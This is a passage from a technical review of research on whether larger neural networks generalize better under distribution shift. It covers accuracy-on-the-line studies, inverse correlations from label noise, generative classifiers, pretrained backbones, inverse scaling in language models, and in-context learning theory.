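| FMoW, satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, wildlife photographs (pretrained models) | Photographs from new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam (models trained from scratch) | Photographs from new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

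For CIFAR-10.2, Miller and colleagues also varied model size, regularization and optimizer settings within each family, and the models stayed on the same line (R² = 0.99). So did networks measured after every epoch of training, and networks trained on as little as 1% of the images.

A larger model that does better in distribution therefore moves up the line and does better on the shifted data too, but the gap between the two accuracies does not necessarily close. One of Miller's simulations uses a line through the origin with a slope of 0.7. On that line, a small model with 70% accuracy in distribution would have 64.3% on the shifted data, and a larger one with 90% would have 81.5%. The gap widens from 5.7 to 8.5 points. At 99% the gap is down to 4.2 points, but the model makes about five times as many errors on the shifted data as on the original.

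On this line, model size also affects out-of-distribution accuracy only through in-distribution accuracy. A smaller model that reached the same in-distribution accuracy by training on more data would sit at the same point, and a larger model with worse in-distribution accuracy would sit lower. If the line held at a double-descent peak, networks near the interpolation threshold would also do badly on a re-collected test set, and the second descent would appear there too. But the line may well not hold at the peak, because the label noise that produces the peak on CIFAR-10 can also break the linear relationship.

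### Where the line fails

On Camelyon17, which contains lymph-node patches from five hospitals, Miller and colleagues found no linear relationship between accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at the new one. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. The spread remained after averaging each model's results over ten training runs and after pretraining on ImageNet, but strong data augmentation reduced it. A developer who enlarges a network and gains a point of accuracy at the training hospitals therefore learns almost nothing about its accuracy at the new one.

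The kind of shift matters even among artificial shifts. When Miller and colleagues added random noise of equal strength in every direction to CIFAR-10 test images, R² was 0.44. Noise with the same pattern of variances and correlations as the images gave 0.93. The equal-strength noise varies a lot in directions where natural images hardly vary, and these directions also mattered in the linear models of Mallinar and colleagues.

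For some years, studies of real data reported almost no inverse correlations between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) performance, which would be more troubling than a lack of correlation. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) argued that researchers had missed them because of how they chose their models. The team trained ten DenseNet-121 networks on Camelyon17 from different random seeds and froze all but the last layer. They then retrained each network's last layer from ten seeds and for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 classifiers.

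Among classifiers built on the same network, higher accuracy at the training hospitals tended to go with lower accuracy at the new one. The range of in-distribution accuracy was narrow, and with some networks the pattern was hard to see. Teney and colleagues therefore trained a more varied set, 24 classifiers at a time, by minimizing

classification loss + λ × Σ ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h).

Here h is the frozen representation of an image, gᵢ is the score of classifier i for its top class, and the sum runs over images and pairs of classifiers. The dot product is large when two classifiers respond to the same changes in h, so the penalty pushes them to rely on different features. In this wider set, accuracy at the new hospital rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a point and then clearly fell.

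They then reproduced the earlier view from their own data. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical line, with similar accuracy at the training hospitals and very different accuracy at the new one. The downward trends within each network were no longer visible. Choosing models by in-distribution accuracy, as most benchmarks recommend, has the same effect because it discards the models that would show a trade-off.

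Inverse relations also appeared on four of the five other datasets tested. One was Waterbirds, with performance measured by worst-group accuracy. In another, a small language model sorted research paper abstracts by subject, with training and test papers from different periods.

This undermines one argument for large models. Teney and colleagues quote an earlier study which speculated that reducing a model's capacity is a poor way to seek better OOD generalization, and they object that this advice assumes a positive relation between in-distribution and OOD performance will persist. But their Camelyon17 experiment varied training time, seeds and the diversity penalty within a single architecture, so it provides no evidence that a smaller DenseNet would have done better.

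A strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy across a whole test set can hide groups of images on which the correlation is reversed. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a gradient-based search to find groups of test images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. Such a search will tend to find some groups like this, so their existence is weak evidence. The stronger evidence is that the groups were semantically coherent and, they report, sometimes made up more than half of a benchmark's standard OOD test set.

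In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen and three co-authors argue that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together on popular benchmarks because those benchmarks lack harmful shifts in spurious correlations. If so, the trend reflects the choice of test data as much as a property of classifiers, and a larger model's gains on these benchmarks are weak evidence of how it would perform at a hospital where a familiar marker no longer indicates the same thing.

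### Noisy labels and irrelevant features

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified conditions under which models with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. They fine-tuned more than 400 pretrained networks on satellite images from FMoW, using four ResNets and a DenseNet and varying layer width, learning rate and weight decay. They selected the images so that 90% followed a fixed pairing of region and label, and added label noise with a probability of 0.5. The OOD test images came from a later period.

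| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Interpolating | Positive |
| Noisy | Interpolating | Negative |
| Noisy | Not interpolating | Positive, but weaker |
| Noisy, with no correlation between region and label | Not specified | Almost none |

The noisy networks that did not interpolate were narrower, more strongly regularized or stopped early. So width can contribute to the reversal by letting a network fit the wrong labels, but wide networks with clean labels showed no reversal. Sanyal and colleagues saw a similar pattern on coloured digits, with networks of 16 to 2,048 units per layer that all reached zero training error. The two accuracies were positively related with up to 15% label noise and negatively related at 20% and 25%. For both experiments, they report this relation across the whole collection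 of networks, so the results don't show how much each accuracy changed with width.

Their explanation starts from what a wrong label demands. Core features point to the correct class, so a model can fit the wrong one only by using features that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose a linear classifier puts weights between τ and M in size on K irrelevant features, and a shift moves each of those features by an independent random amount. Let γ be the average movement against the weights,

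γ = −Σ wᵢνᵢ / Σ |wᵢ|,

where wᵢ is the weight on feature i and νᵢ its mean movement. Let σ measure the scatter of the movements and C be the largest score of any example that the model classifies as positive. If C is below Kτγ, the shift flips a positive classification with a probability of at least

1 − exp( −K(τγ − C/K)² / (2σ²M²) ).

If there are 100 irrelevant features, each with a weight of 0.1, and the shift moves each feature's mean by 0.25 in the direction that lowers the score, then with σ = 0.5 and C = 1 that probability is at least 98.9%. The shift in each feature lowers the score by only 0.025 on average, but the total drop averages 2.5.

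Fitting wrong labels distorts a model's weights, which can lead to both the double-descent peak and Sanyal's reversal. The peak appears only near the interpolation threshold and fades as larger models spread the fit to those labels over more features. The reversal can occur away from the threshold, as long as a distribution shift acts through many weights in the same harmful direction.

A calculation shows why the second descent may not help here. Suppose irrelevant features have variance 1, and a model uses 100 of them, each with a weight of 0.1, to memorize wrong training labels. On new in-distribution examples, their contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total with a typical size of about 1. With 10,000 such features, the model can memorize the same labels using weights of 0.001. The typical total is then 0.1, so in-distribution error is lower. But if a shift moves every feature by 0.25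 in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight, the score drops by 2.5 in both cases.

The weak point in Sanyal and colleagues' simulations is that they set the shift against the weights of the classifier they had just trained, whereas a natural shift, such as a move to a new hospital, is not chosen to oppose the classifier. When they turned the shift away from that direction, the inverse relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy persisted up to about 45 degrees and then gradually became positive. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions would be at nearly 90 degrees to the weights, and Miller's Gaussian model predicts a linear relation between the two accuracies for shifts unrelated to the classifier. Natural shifts probably oppose a model's weights mainly when the model has learned a spurious feature. This fits the finding that the relation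 reversed in the satellite networks only when region and label were correlated.

In the simulations with 20% label noise, a larger training set raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because there were more wrong labels to memorize. Nakkiran and colleagues also found cases in which more data hurt, but in those cases it lowered in-distribution performance.

### Larger ResNets and a different training objective

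*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) tests the effect of size directly on several of these datasets. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 were each trained from scratch with four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay. On Camelyon17 and Waterbirds, the larger networks did no better. On FMoW, ResNet-101 improved on ResNet-50, but ResNet-152 brought no further gain. The sweep covers a narrow range, since the networks differ mainly in depth and the largest has little more than twice the parameters of the smallest. The results give no sign that size was harmful or that increasing it further would solve the problem.

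Li and colleagues ran the sweep to rule out size as the explanation for another result. An ordinary classifier is *discriminative*: it learns p(y | x), the probability of a label given an image. A *generative* classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of an image given its label, and picks the label that maximizes p(x | y)p(y). For images, they used a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. They added many samples of random noise to each image, measured the network's average error in predicting the noise under each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest error. For text, they placed a marker for the label before the passage and chose the label under which a language model assigned the passage the highest probability.

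The table compares these classifiers with ERM. Li and colleagues trained all the models from scratch and chose settings by in-distribution accuracy.

| Dataset | In-distribution accuracy, ERM | In-distribution accuracy, generative | Accuracy under shift, ERM | Accuracy under shift, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (worst group) | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (worst group) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
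| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (later years, worst region) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (worst group) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers fell on the same line relating in-distribution accuracy to accuracy under shift as the discriminative ones, but scored higher on both. On CelebA and CivilComments, they were more accurate under shift than that line would predict from their in-distribution accuracy.

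The image comparison is uneven because the diffusion model has 395 million parameters and the ResNet-50 has 26 million. In the text comparison, both models had the same architecture and parameter count, and worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 35.7% for the discriminative model and 61.4% for the generative one. To test whether a model learns better features by modelling the text, Li and colleagues also trained the discriminative model to predict the text without conditioning on the label. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, so better features did not explain the generative model's advantage.

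They think the models differ because a generative model still has more to learn after a shortcut works. A discriminative model that can classify most birds by their background soon has almost no loss on those images, so they stop influencing its weights. It then memorizes the exceptions, as in Sagawa and colleagues' account. A generative model has to model the whole image, including the bird, and can always raise the probability of an example a little further. Measurements on CivilComments are consistent with this explanation: the gradient from majority examples quickly vanished in the discriminative model, but in the generative model it stayed about as large as the gradient from minority examples and even grew slightly.

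To examine why a classifier that learns both kinds of feature relies more on the core one, Li and colleagues used a linear problem with a core feature, a spurious feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and 1,024 noise features. Their generative method, linear discriminant analysis, fits a normal distribution to each class, with separate means and a common covariance. It gives less weight to features that vary a lot within a class, and with as few as 16 examples it put almost no weight on the spurious feature. Logistic regression needed thousands of examples to do the same. This advantage depends on the core feature being more consistent within each class than the spurious one. When the researchers quadrupled the core feature's standard deviation, from 0.15 to 0.6, discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression both in distribution and under shift.

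Larger generative classifiers don't always do better under shift either. They did better on FMoW and CivilComments, both in distribution and under shift, but on Camelyon17 a small one did significantly better at the new hospital than one 5.5 times as large. Li and colleagues attribute this to overfitting a limited training set. Generative classifiers also take a lot of compute to run. Classifying a single Camelyon17 patch takes 100 noise samples for each of two labels, or 200 passes through the network, while a ResNet needs one pass.

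### Pretrained backbones: size or data

Large models look much better when developers fine-tune a pretrained network, or backbone. Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection*, fine-tuned 100 pretrained models with 3 to 600 million parameters on Camelyon17 and four benchmarks with several visual domains each. They compared their best models with earlier results for ResNet-50, the usual backbone on these benchmarks.

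| Benchmark | ResNet-50 with ERM | ResNet-50 with the best specialized method | Best larger backbone with ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 88.1% | 89.1% | 96.7% |
| OfficeHome | 62.7% | 64.7% | 87.4% |
| VLCS | 76.4% | 77.5% | 82.2% |
| DomainNet | 58.4% | 59.5% | 77.8% |

Replacing the backbone helped far more than replacing the training method. But the better backbones in the last column differ in design and training data as well as size. They are vision transformers, a newer design, and were trained on about 14 million images, compared with 1.4 million in the standard version of ImageNet.

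Other comparisons in the study suggest that model size and pretraining data each help. Within almost every family of architectures, models with more parameters had lower OOD error, and on PACS the error fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Enlarging the pretraining set while keeping the architecture fixed also lowered OOD error. Larger models were also better calibrated on the new domains, meaning that their confidence scores were closer to their actual accuracy. The Camelyon17 results followed the same trends, unlike those of the ResNets that Li and colleagues trained from scratch.

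How a model was pretrained can matter more than its size. EfficientNets, which were designed by an automated search for high ImageNet accuracy, did worse on new domains than expected from that accuracy. Some newer training recipes for ResNets raised ImageNet accuracy without changing the number of parameters, but often lowered accuracy on the new domains after fine-tuning.

Teney's objection also applies to this study. Naganuma and colleagues chose learning rates and weight decay by accuracy on the training domains, so they would have missed any setting that gave up some of that accuracy for better OOD performance. They also tested each benchmark on one held-out domain. Neither choice is likely to have created gains of 20 points, but both make the study poorly suited to finding cases where larger models do worse OOD.

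Pretraining can change out-of-distribution accuracy even when model size is held fixed. *When Domain Generalization meets Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) tests a method that has to recognize known classes and discover new ones in an unseen domain. With the same vision transformer, ViT-B/16, overall accuracy on PACS was 73.3% after pretraining with DINO, 87.7% with its successor DINOv2 and 90.1% with CLIP. DINO and DINOv2 learn from images alone, without the captions that CLIP uses. With a ResNet-50 backbone, however, CLIP's broader pretraining gave lower accuracy (25.4%) than ordinary ImageNet pretraining (55.0%).

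Size may partly determine how much a network gains from pretraining. In *Infrared Object Detection with Ultra Small ConvNets* (2025), ImageNet pretraining improved performance on unseen DomainNet domains for large backbones and some moderate ones. For the smallest backbones, training from random weights was competitive. Performance can therefore improve more with size among pretrained models than among models trained from scratch, which would help explain why Pham and colleagues found that size helped only their pretrained models.

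The backbone may also have seen images from the supposedly new domains during pretraining. Naganuma and colleagues left models trained on billions of web images out of their main comparison because that data might include pictures like the test images. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024), Teterwak, Saito and colleagues examined this problem in CLIP-type models, which place images and text in a common space. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each test image lay to a description of its correct label. They then fine-tuned the model on other domains and checked which test images it classified correctly.

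Teterwak and colleagues found that accuracy was close to perfect for images that were near their label before fine-tuning, and could be almost zero for those that were far away. Having a similar-looking picture in the pretraining data predicted success much less well. Every fine-tuning method they tested, including recent ones with excellent overall scores, did poorly on the images far from their labels. Some of those images may be ambiguous or mislabelled, but the result suggests that fine-tuning mostly preserves what the model learned in pretraining, and that a high score on an "unseen" domain often reflects earlier exposure to the concept. They split the test images using a backbone of one size, so their results do not show whether a larger one trained on the same data would bring more images close to their labels.

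## Language and vision-language models of increasing size

Out-of-distribution data is harder to identify for a large language model than for a fine-tuned image model, where researchers can at least name the domains they left out. Developers pretrain large language models on huge collections of text, mostly from the internet, so a new question may resemble thousands of training pages or none, and outsiders usually can't check.

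Large language models also rarely fit their pretraining data perfectly. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) examines whether a model's loss on a passage shows if the passage was in its training data, using models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. The test works almost perfectly when a large model has overfitted a tiny dataset. As the dataset outgrows the model's capacity, the test's score falls toward 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Explanations that assume a perfect fit, such as Nakkiran's account of the double-descent peak or Wald's theorem, therefore don't apply directly to pretraining. If larger language models do worse on some tasks, the cause is probably something other than a perfect fit to the pretraining data.

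### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The best-known examples come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that 11 of the 99 entries won prizes. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind trained with about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ arithmetic operations. They call a model "larger" if it used more training compute, whether from more parameters or more text, so the results do not isolate the effect of model size.

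They suggest four causes, which the table illustrates with one winning task each.

| Suggested cause | Example task | What larger models tended to do |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized text outweighs the instruction | End "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy" | Write "fonder" |
| The model imitates common human mistakes | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | Answer "no" |
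| An easier task resembles the real one | Is a beagle not a type of dog, or not a type of pigeon? | Choose "dog" |
| The prompt contains correct but misleading examples | Judge whether a bet was wise, after ten examples in which wise bets won and unwise ones lost | Judge by the outcome |

The betting task is a small-scale version of the spurious correlations in Waterbirds. The outcome of each bet agrees with its expected value in the ten examples, but they conflict in the final question. Small models answered about half the questions correctly, apparently because they could neither work out expected values nor pick up the pattern. Beyond about 10²² operations, many models picked up the pattern and scored below chance.

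In some of these declines, the small models' high scores overstate their ability. In the task about John's pet, the right answer to every question is "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" scores 100%. In most model families, accuracy fell from near 100% to near 0% as the models grew. This may reflect a change in the models' default answer as much as a loss of reasoning ability.

Whether larger models do better also depends on the measure here. McKenzie and colleagues cite tests of Codex, a model that writes computer code, on prompts containing subtle bugs. Larger versions wrote correct code more often after such prompts, but the gap between their performance on buggy and clean prompts widened.

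### Trends that turned upward

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 tasks on PaLM, a Google model family. The largest PaLM model had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As size increased, performance still declined on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one.

McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six U-shaped tasks, including the one about finishing quotations, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones despite their late improvement. They also found the opposite pattern on a task in which the model has to repeat or capitalize a sentence without obeying any command inside it. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ operations, then declined as the models became good enough at following instructions to obey those commands.

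Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task, such as answering the question about beagles without the "not". Small models can't do either task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor, so they are wrong more often than if they had guessed. The largest models can do the real task. The researchers call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

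### Why this is not double descent

Double descent and the distractor explanation both describe a fall and recovery in accuracy, but in double descent the low point occurs near the interpolation threshold, and the distractor explanation involves no such threshold. McKenzie and colleagues define inverse scaling as performance getting worse while loss on the training objective improves.

Wei and colleagues' prompting experiments also count against an explanation based on interpolation. When they added one solved example to the prompt, the four declining trends became U-shaped or flat. Changing the prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't move an interpolation threshold.

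Averaging separately trained networks lowers the double-descent peak. On the contest tasks, however, models from different developers often gave the same wrong answer, and averaging would not correct those errors.

### The same tasks in 2025 and 2026

Leading models now do well on most of the tasks. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine of them on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which can write out their reasoning before answering. All three models scored above 98% on the task about John's pet, and most were nearly perfect on the betting task. The study varied reasoning length rather than model size. Longer reasoning mostly helped or made no difference, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on the quotation task when it reasoned than when it answered directly.

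The study also introduced new tasks on which models performed worse when they reasoned longer. In one, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, they tended to give more weight to sleep and stress and less to hours of study, which predicted grades better. Adding examples to the prompt largely corrected this.

Another contest task redefines a familiar term, for instance by setting π to 462 and asking for its first digit. The largest PaLM model scored no better than chance on it. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) reports that GPT-6-astra followed the new definition on 99.8% of the 1,244 original items, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%.

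Models still make errors when the prompt leaves out the definition. Wu and Xiao wrote questions about two invented workplaces that use some common words in a special sense. The table shows the models' error rates without the workplace's definitions.

| Type of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a special meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
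| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

GPT-6-astra made fewer errors of every kind than DeepSeek, but its gap between special and usual meanings was slightly wider (32 percentage points versus 29). On a larger set of these questions, giving DeepSeek the definition raised its accuracy from 70% to 97%. The models lacked a fact about the workplace that better general knowledge of English cannot supply.

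Researchers still report cases of inverse scaling. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems in standard benchmarks on which smaller models beat larger ones. These make up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark. Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48–68% on them, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41–54%. The researchers selected the problems because larger models did worse on them, so chance must account for part of the difference. Asking for brief answers cut the gap by about two thirds, which suggests that the larger models often could solve the problems but went wrong when they answered at length.

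### When extra depth does harm

In *in-context learning*, a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. This allows cleaner tests of the effect of model size, because researchers can train small transformers from scratch on data whose distribution they know exactly.

In *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025) solved one such case mathematically. Each prompt contains inputs and labels that follow a linear relation, which changes from prompt to prompt, and the model has to predict the label of a new input. The model uses linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different parts of a prompt. Each of its L layers in effect performs one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt.

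When the prompts are long and the inputs have the same variances in every pretraining prompt, training sets the step size in each direction to 1 divided by the variance in that direction. A single layer then finds the right weight, so extra layers bring no benefit on the training distribution.

Now suppose that the variance in some direction is s times as large at test time. Each layer then multiplies the remaining error in the weight by 1 − s. Relative to a model that always predicts zero, the squared error from that direction is

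(1 − s)^(2L).

| Test variance ÷ training variance (s) | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 4 | L = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.00002 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 2.25 | 5.1 | 26 | 657 |

Depth helps when s is between 0 and 2 but does harm above 2, because each step then overshoots by more than the last. If the true weight is 1 and s = 2.5, the estimate goes from 0 to 2.5, then to −1.25, then to 4.375. A developer who tested only on the training distribution would see no difference between a two-layer model and an eight-layer one.

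In another version of the problem, Bordelon and colleagues make pretraining more varied by rotating the inputs at random in each prompt, so the high-variance directions keep changing. The model can no longer store a separate step size for each direction, so it learns a single step size for all of them. Extra layers then reduce the error even with unlimited examples in the prompt, because one step of a single size cannot suit directions with different variances.

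Suppose, for example, that two directions have variances of 1 and 0.4 in pretraining and that these are swapped at test time. A model trained only on the original arrangement has s = 2.5 in one direction, where its relative squared error after eight layers is 657. Suppose a model trained on rotated inputs uses a step size of 1 in both directions. It finds the weight in the high-variance direction in one layer, whichever direction that is, and multiplies the error in the other direction by 0.6 at each layer. The relative squared error in that other direction is 0.13 after two layers and 0.0003 after eight.

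Rotation removes the harm by making the changed directions part of the training distribution, but extra layers still increase the error if the step size multiplied by the test variance exceeds 2.

### Larger transformers outside their training range

The theory also implies that changing the relation between inputs and labels should do no harm if the input variances stay the same. Standard transformers don't behave this way. In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) trained transformers with ordinary attention on functions of the form f(x) = ax + b, drawing a and b from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. At test time they raised this standard deviation to as much as 10.

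All the models failed, but the larger ones had smaller errors. At a standard deviation of 10, the squared error was 153 for a model with one layer and one attention head and 65 for one with 18 layers and eight heads. Always predicting zero gave an error of 199. The largest models also had wider layers, so the improvement cannot be attributed to depth alone.

Even the largest model did far worse than simply averaging the labels of the three nearest examples in the prompt, which gave an error of 4. Linear regression would have been exact, since the data contained no noise. Naim and colleagues found that their models never predicted values beyond certain limits, which were often close to the largest and smallest values in training. A bigger network trained on the same data was more accurate, but it had not learned the general method.

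Widening the range of the training data helped more than increasing the model's size. With a six-layer model, the error at a standard deviation of 10 was 44% of the error from always predicting zero. That share fell to 12% when the training functions were drawn evenly from a range of −5 to 5, although the test inputs were slightly different. The model became a little less precise on functions like those in the original training data.

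### A bound on tolerable shift

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, argue that capacity itself makes in-context learning more robust. They study a single layer of linear attention on regression tasks, and let an adversary move the distribution of tasks by a distance of up to ρ. They bound the worst error by

error without the shift + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a term of order 1/N,

where d is the number of inputs, N is the number of examples in the prompt, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and m is the size of each attention head, which serves as the measure of capacity. If the term with m dominates, the tolerable shift grows with √m, so a head four times as large can withstand twice the shift.

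Under the bound, this growth has a limit because the term C₂ρ²/√N does not shrink with m. The researchers give C₂ as 1/2, so with 100 examples and an allowed increase in error of 0.2, the bound provides no guarantee for shifts above 2, however large the heads are. The proof also treats the trained model as a form of ridge regression whose formula does not contain m, so the factor √(d/m) rests on a separate assumption about how sensitivity scales with the heads.

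The researchers then tested 21 pretrained language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. They flipped the labels of some examples in the prompt and recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight examples, that share was 0.44 for Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, 0.51 with 1.5 billion and 0.59 with 3 billion. With four examples, it was slightly higher for the 3-billion model (0.60) than for the 7-billion one (0.57). The share was near zero for models that did poorly even with correct labels.

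These results fit a general advantage for more capable models, but they barely test the square-root law. The Qwen models have only two head sizes, 64 and 128. Under the law, doubling the head size should raise the tolerable shift by 41%, but the measured rise was 16%, and the number of parameters also tripled. Some of the reported limits exceed 0.5, the largest share of flipped labels that Zhang and colleagues describe using, so those limits appear to be extrapolations.

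It is also unclear how a robust model should respond to flipped labels. If most of the examples in a prompt have flipped labels, a model that still gives the usual answer is relying on its pretraining rather than the prompt. That behavior counts as robustness in this test, but it counted as failure in the task that redefines π.

### Changing the mixture of text and captions

Developers can also create a shift themselves by changing the training data partway through. Many vision-language models begin as language models trained only on text and later train on images with captions. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, measured what this does to models with 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters. They fit the loss with terms for the amount of data and the model's size N, plus a term for the shift that is proportional to

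± N^(−γ).

The sign is positive for text because a late switch to captions makes the model worse at predicting text. It is negative for captions because training on them in a dense block at the end lowers the caption loss. The fitted γ is 0.5 for captions, so a model four times as large gets half the benefit. The fitted γ for text is 0.02, which the researchers treat as zero.

They then trained models on a fixed amount of text and captions, either mixing the two throughout or saving the captions for a second stage. The table gives the difference in loss compared with mixing throughout.

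| Share of captions in the second stage | Model size | Reduction in caption loss | Increase in text loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 300 million | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| 78% | 1 billion | 0.063 | 0.133 |
| 100% | 300 million | 0.159 | 2.904 |
| 100% | 1 billion | 0.095 | 2.828 |

The larger model had lower text loss under every schedule, but it did not withstand the switch to captions any better. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, a second stage of pure captions cut the smaller model's accuracy from 36.9% to 29.4% and the larger model's from 48.6% to 31.4%. The smaller model started closer to the 25% expected from guessing, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

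The caption result means that the order of the data affects caption loss less in larger models. This does not indicate growing robustness, because the effect that shrinks is a benefit of the shift. That benefit may have little practical value anyway, since Liew and colleagues found that lower caption loss did not consistently improve scores on tests of visual understanding.

### The case for limiting capacity

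*Epistemic Compression* (Lukas, 2026) takes the opposite position to *Bigger Is Safer*. Lukas argues that where rules change over time, as in medicine and finance, extra capacity mainly captures patterns that will soon stop holding. He therefore recommends that developers choose a structure that cannot represent such patterns, instead of relying on penalties added afterwards. By complexity he means the number of independent quantities that describe a model's behaviour, so a model with a billion parameters could still count as simple. He accepts that very large models do well where the rules are stable and data are plentiful, as in protein folding.

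His first example uses 1.35 million loan records. Under later economic conditions, a transformer's AUC fell by 0.039 from its training value of 0.720, and the AUC of a model built from many decision trees fell by 0.020. The AUC of a logistic regression with eight features chosen by experts rose by 0.020. The more complex models were less stable, but these changes do not show which model ranked new borrowers best.

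In the second example, predicting deaths in intensive care, a neural network's AUC fell from 0.954 in training to 0.760 on later patients, with a low of 0.740. A logistic regression's AUC stayed between 0.716 and 0.739. Lukas considers the logistic regression better because its performance was more stable. But the network's worst result on later patients was slightly better than the logistic regression's best result in any period. If stability were the standard, a model that ranked patients at random would be better still, since its AUC would stay at 0.5 in every period.

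Lukas also reviewed 15 published applications and scored how unstable each one's conditions were. The score matched the type of model that performed better in 13 of them, including eight of the ten with unstable conditions. He calls this review exploratory, and he chose only applications with published tests under distribution shift, which left out language modelling. In one of the two mismatches, predicting psychiatric readmission, the complex model performed better, but later analysis showed that it relied on administrative shortcuts such as the timing of medication records.

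His simulation enlarges a model by giving it more spurious features, not by widening it, so larger models predictably do worse when those features stop predicting the label. Experts chose the features for the simple models in the loan and hospital examples, and those models may be stable more because of that expertise than because of their size. The examples give developers good reason to test a small expert-designed model alongside a large one when conditions drift, but they do not show that the small one will be more accurate.
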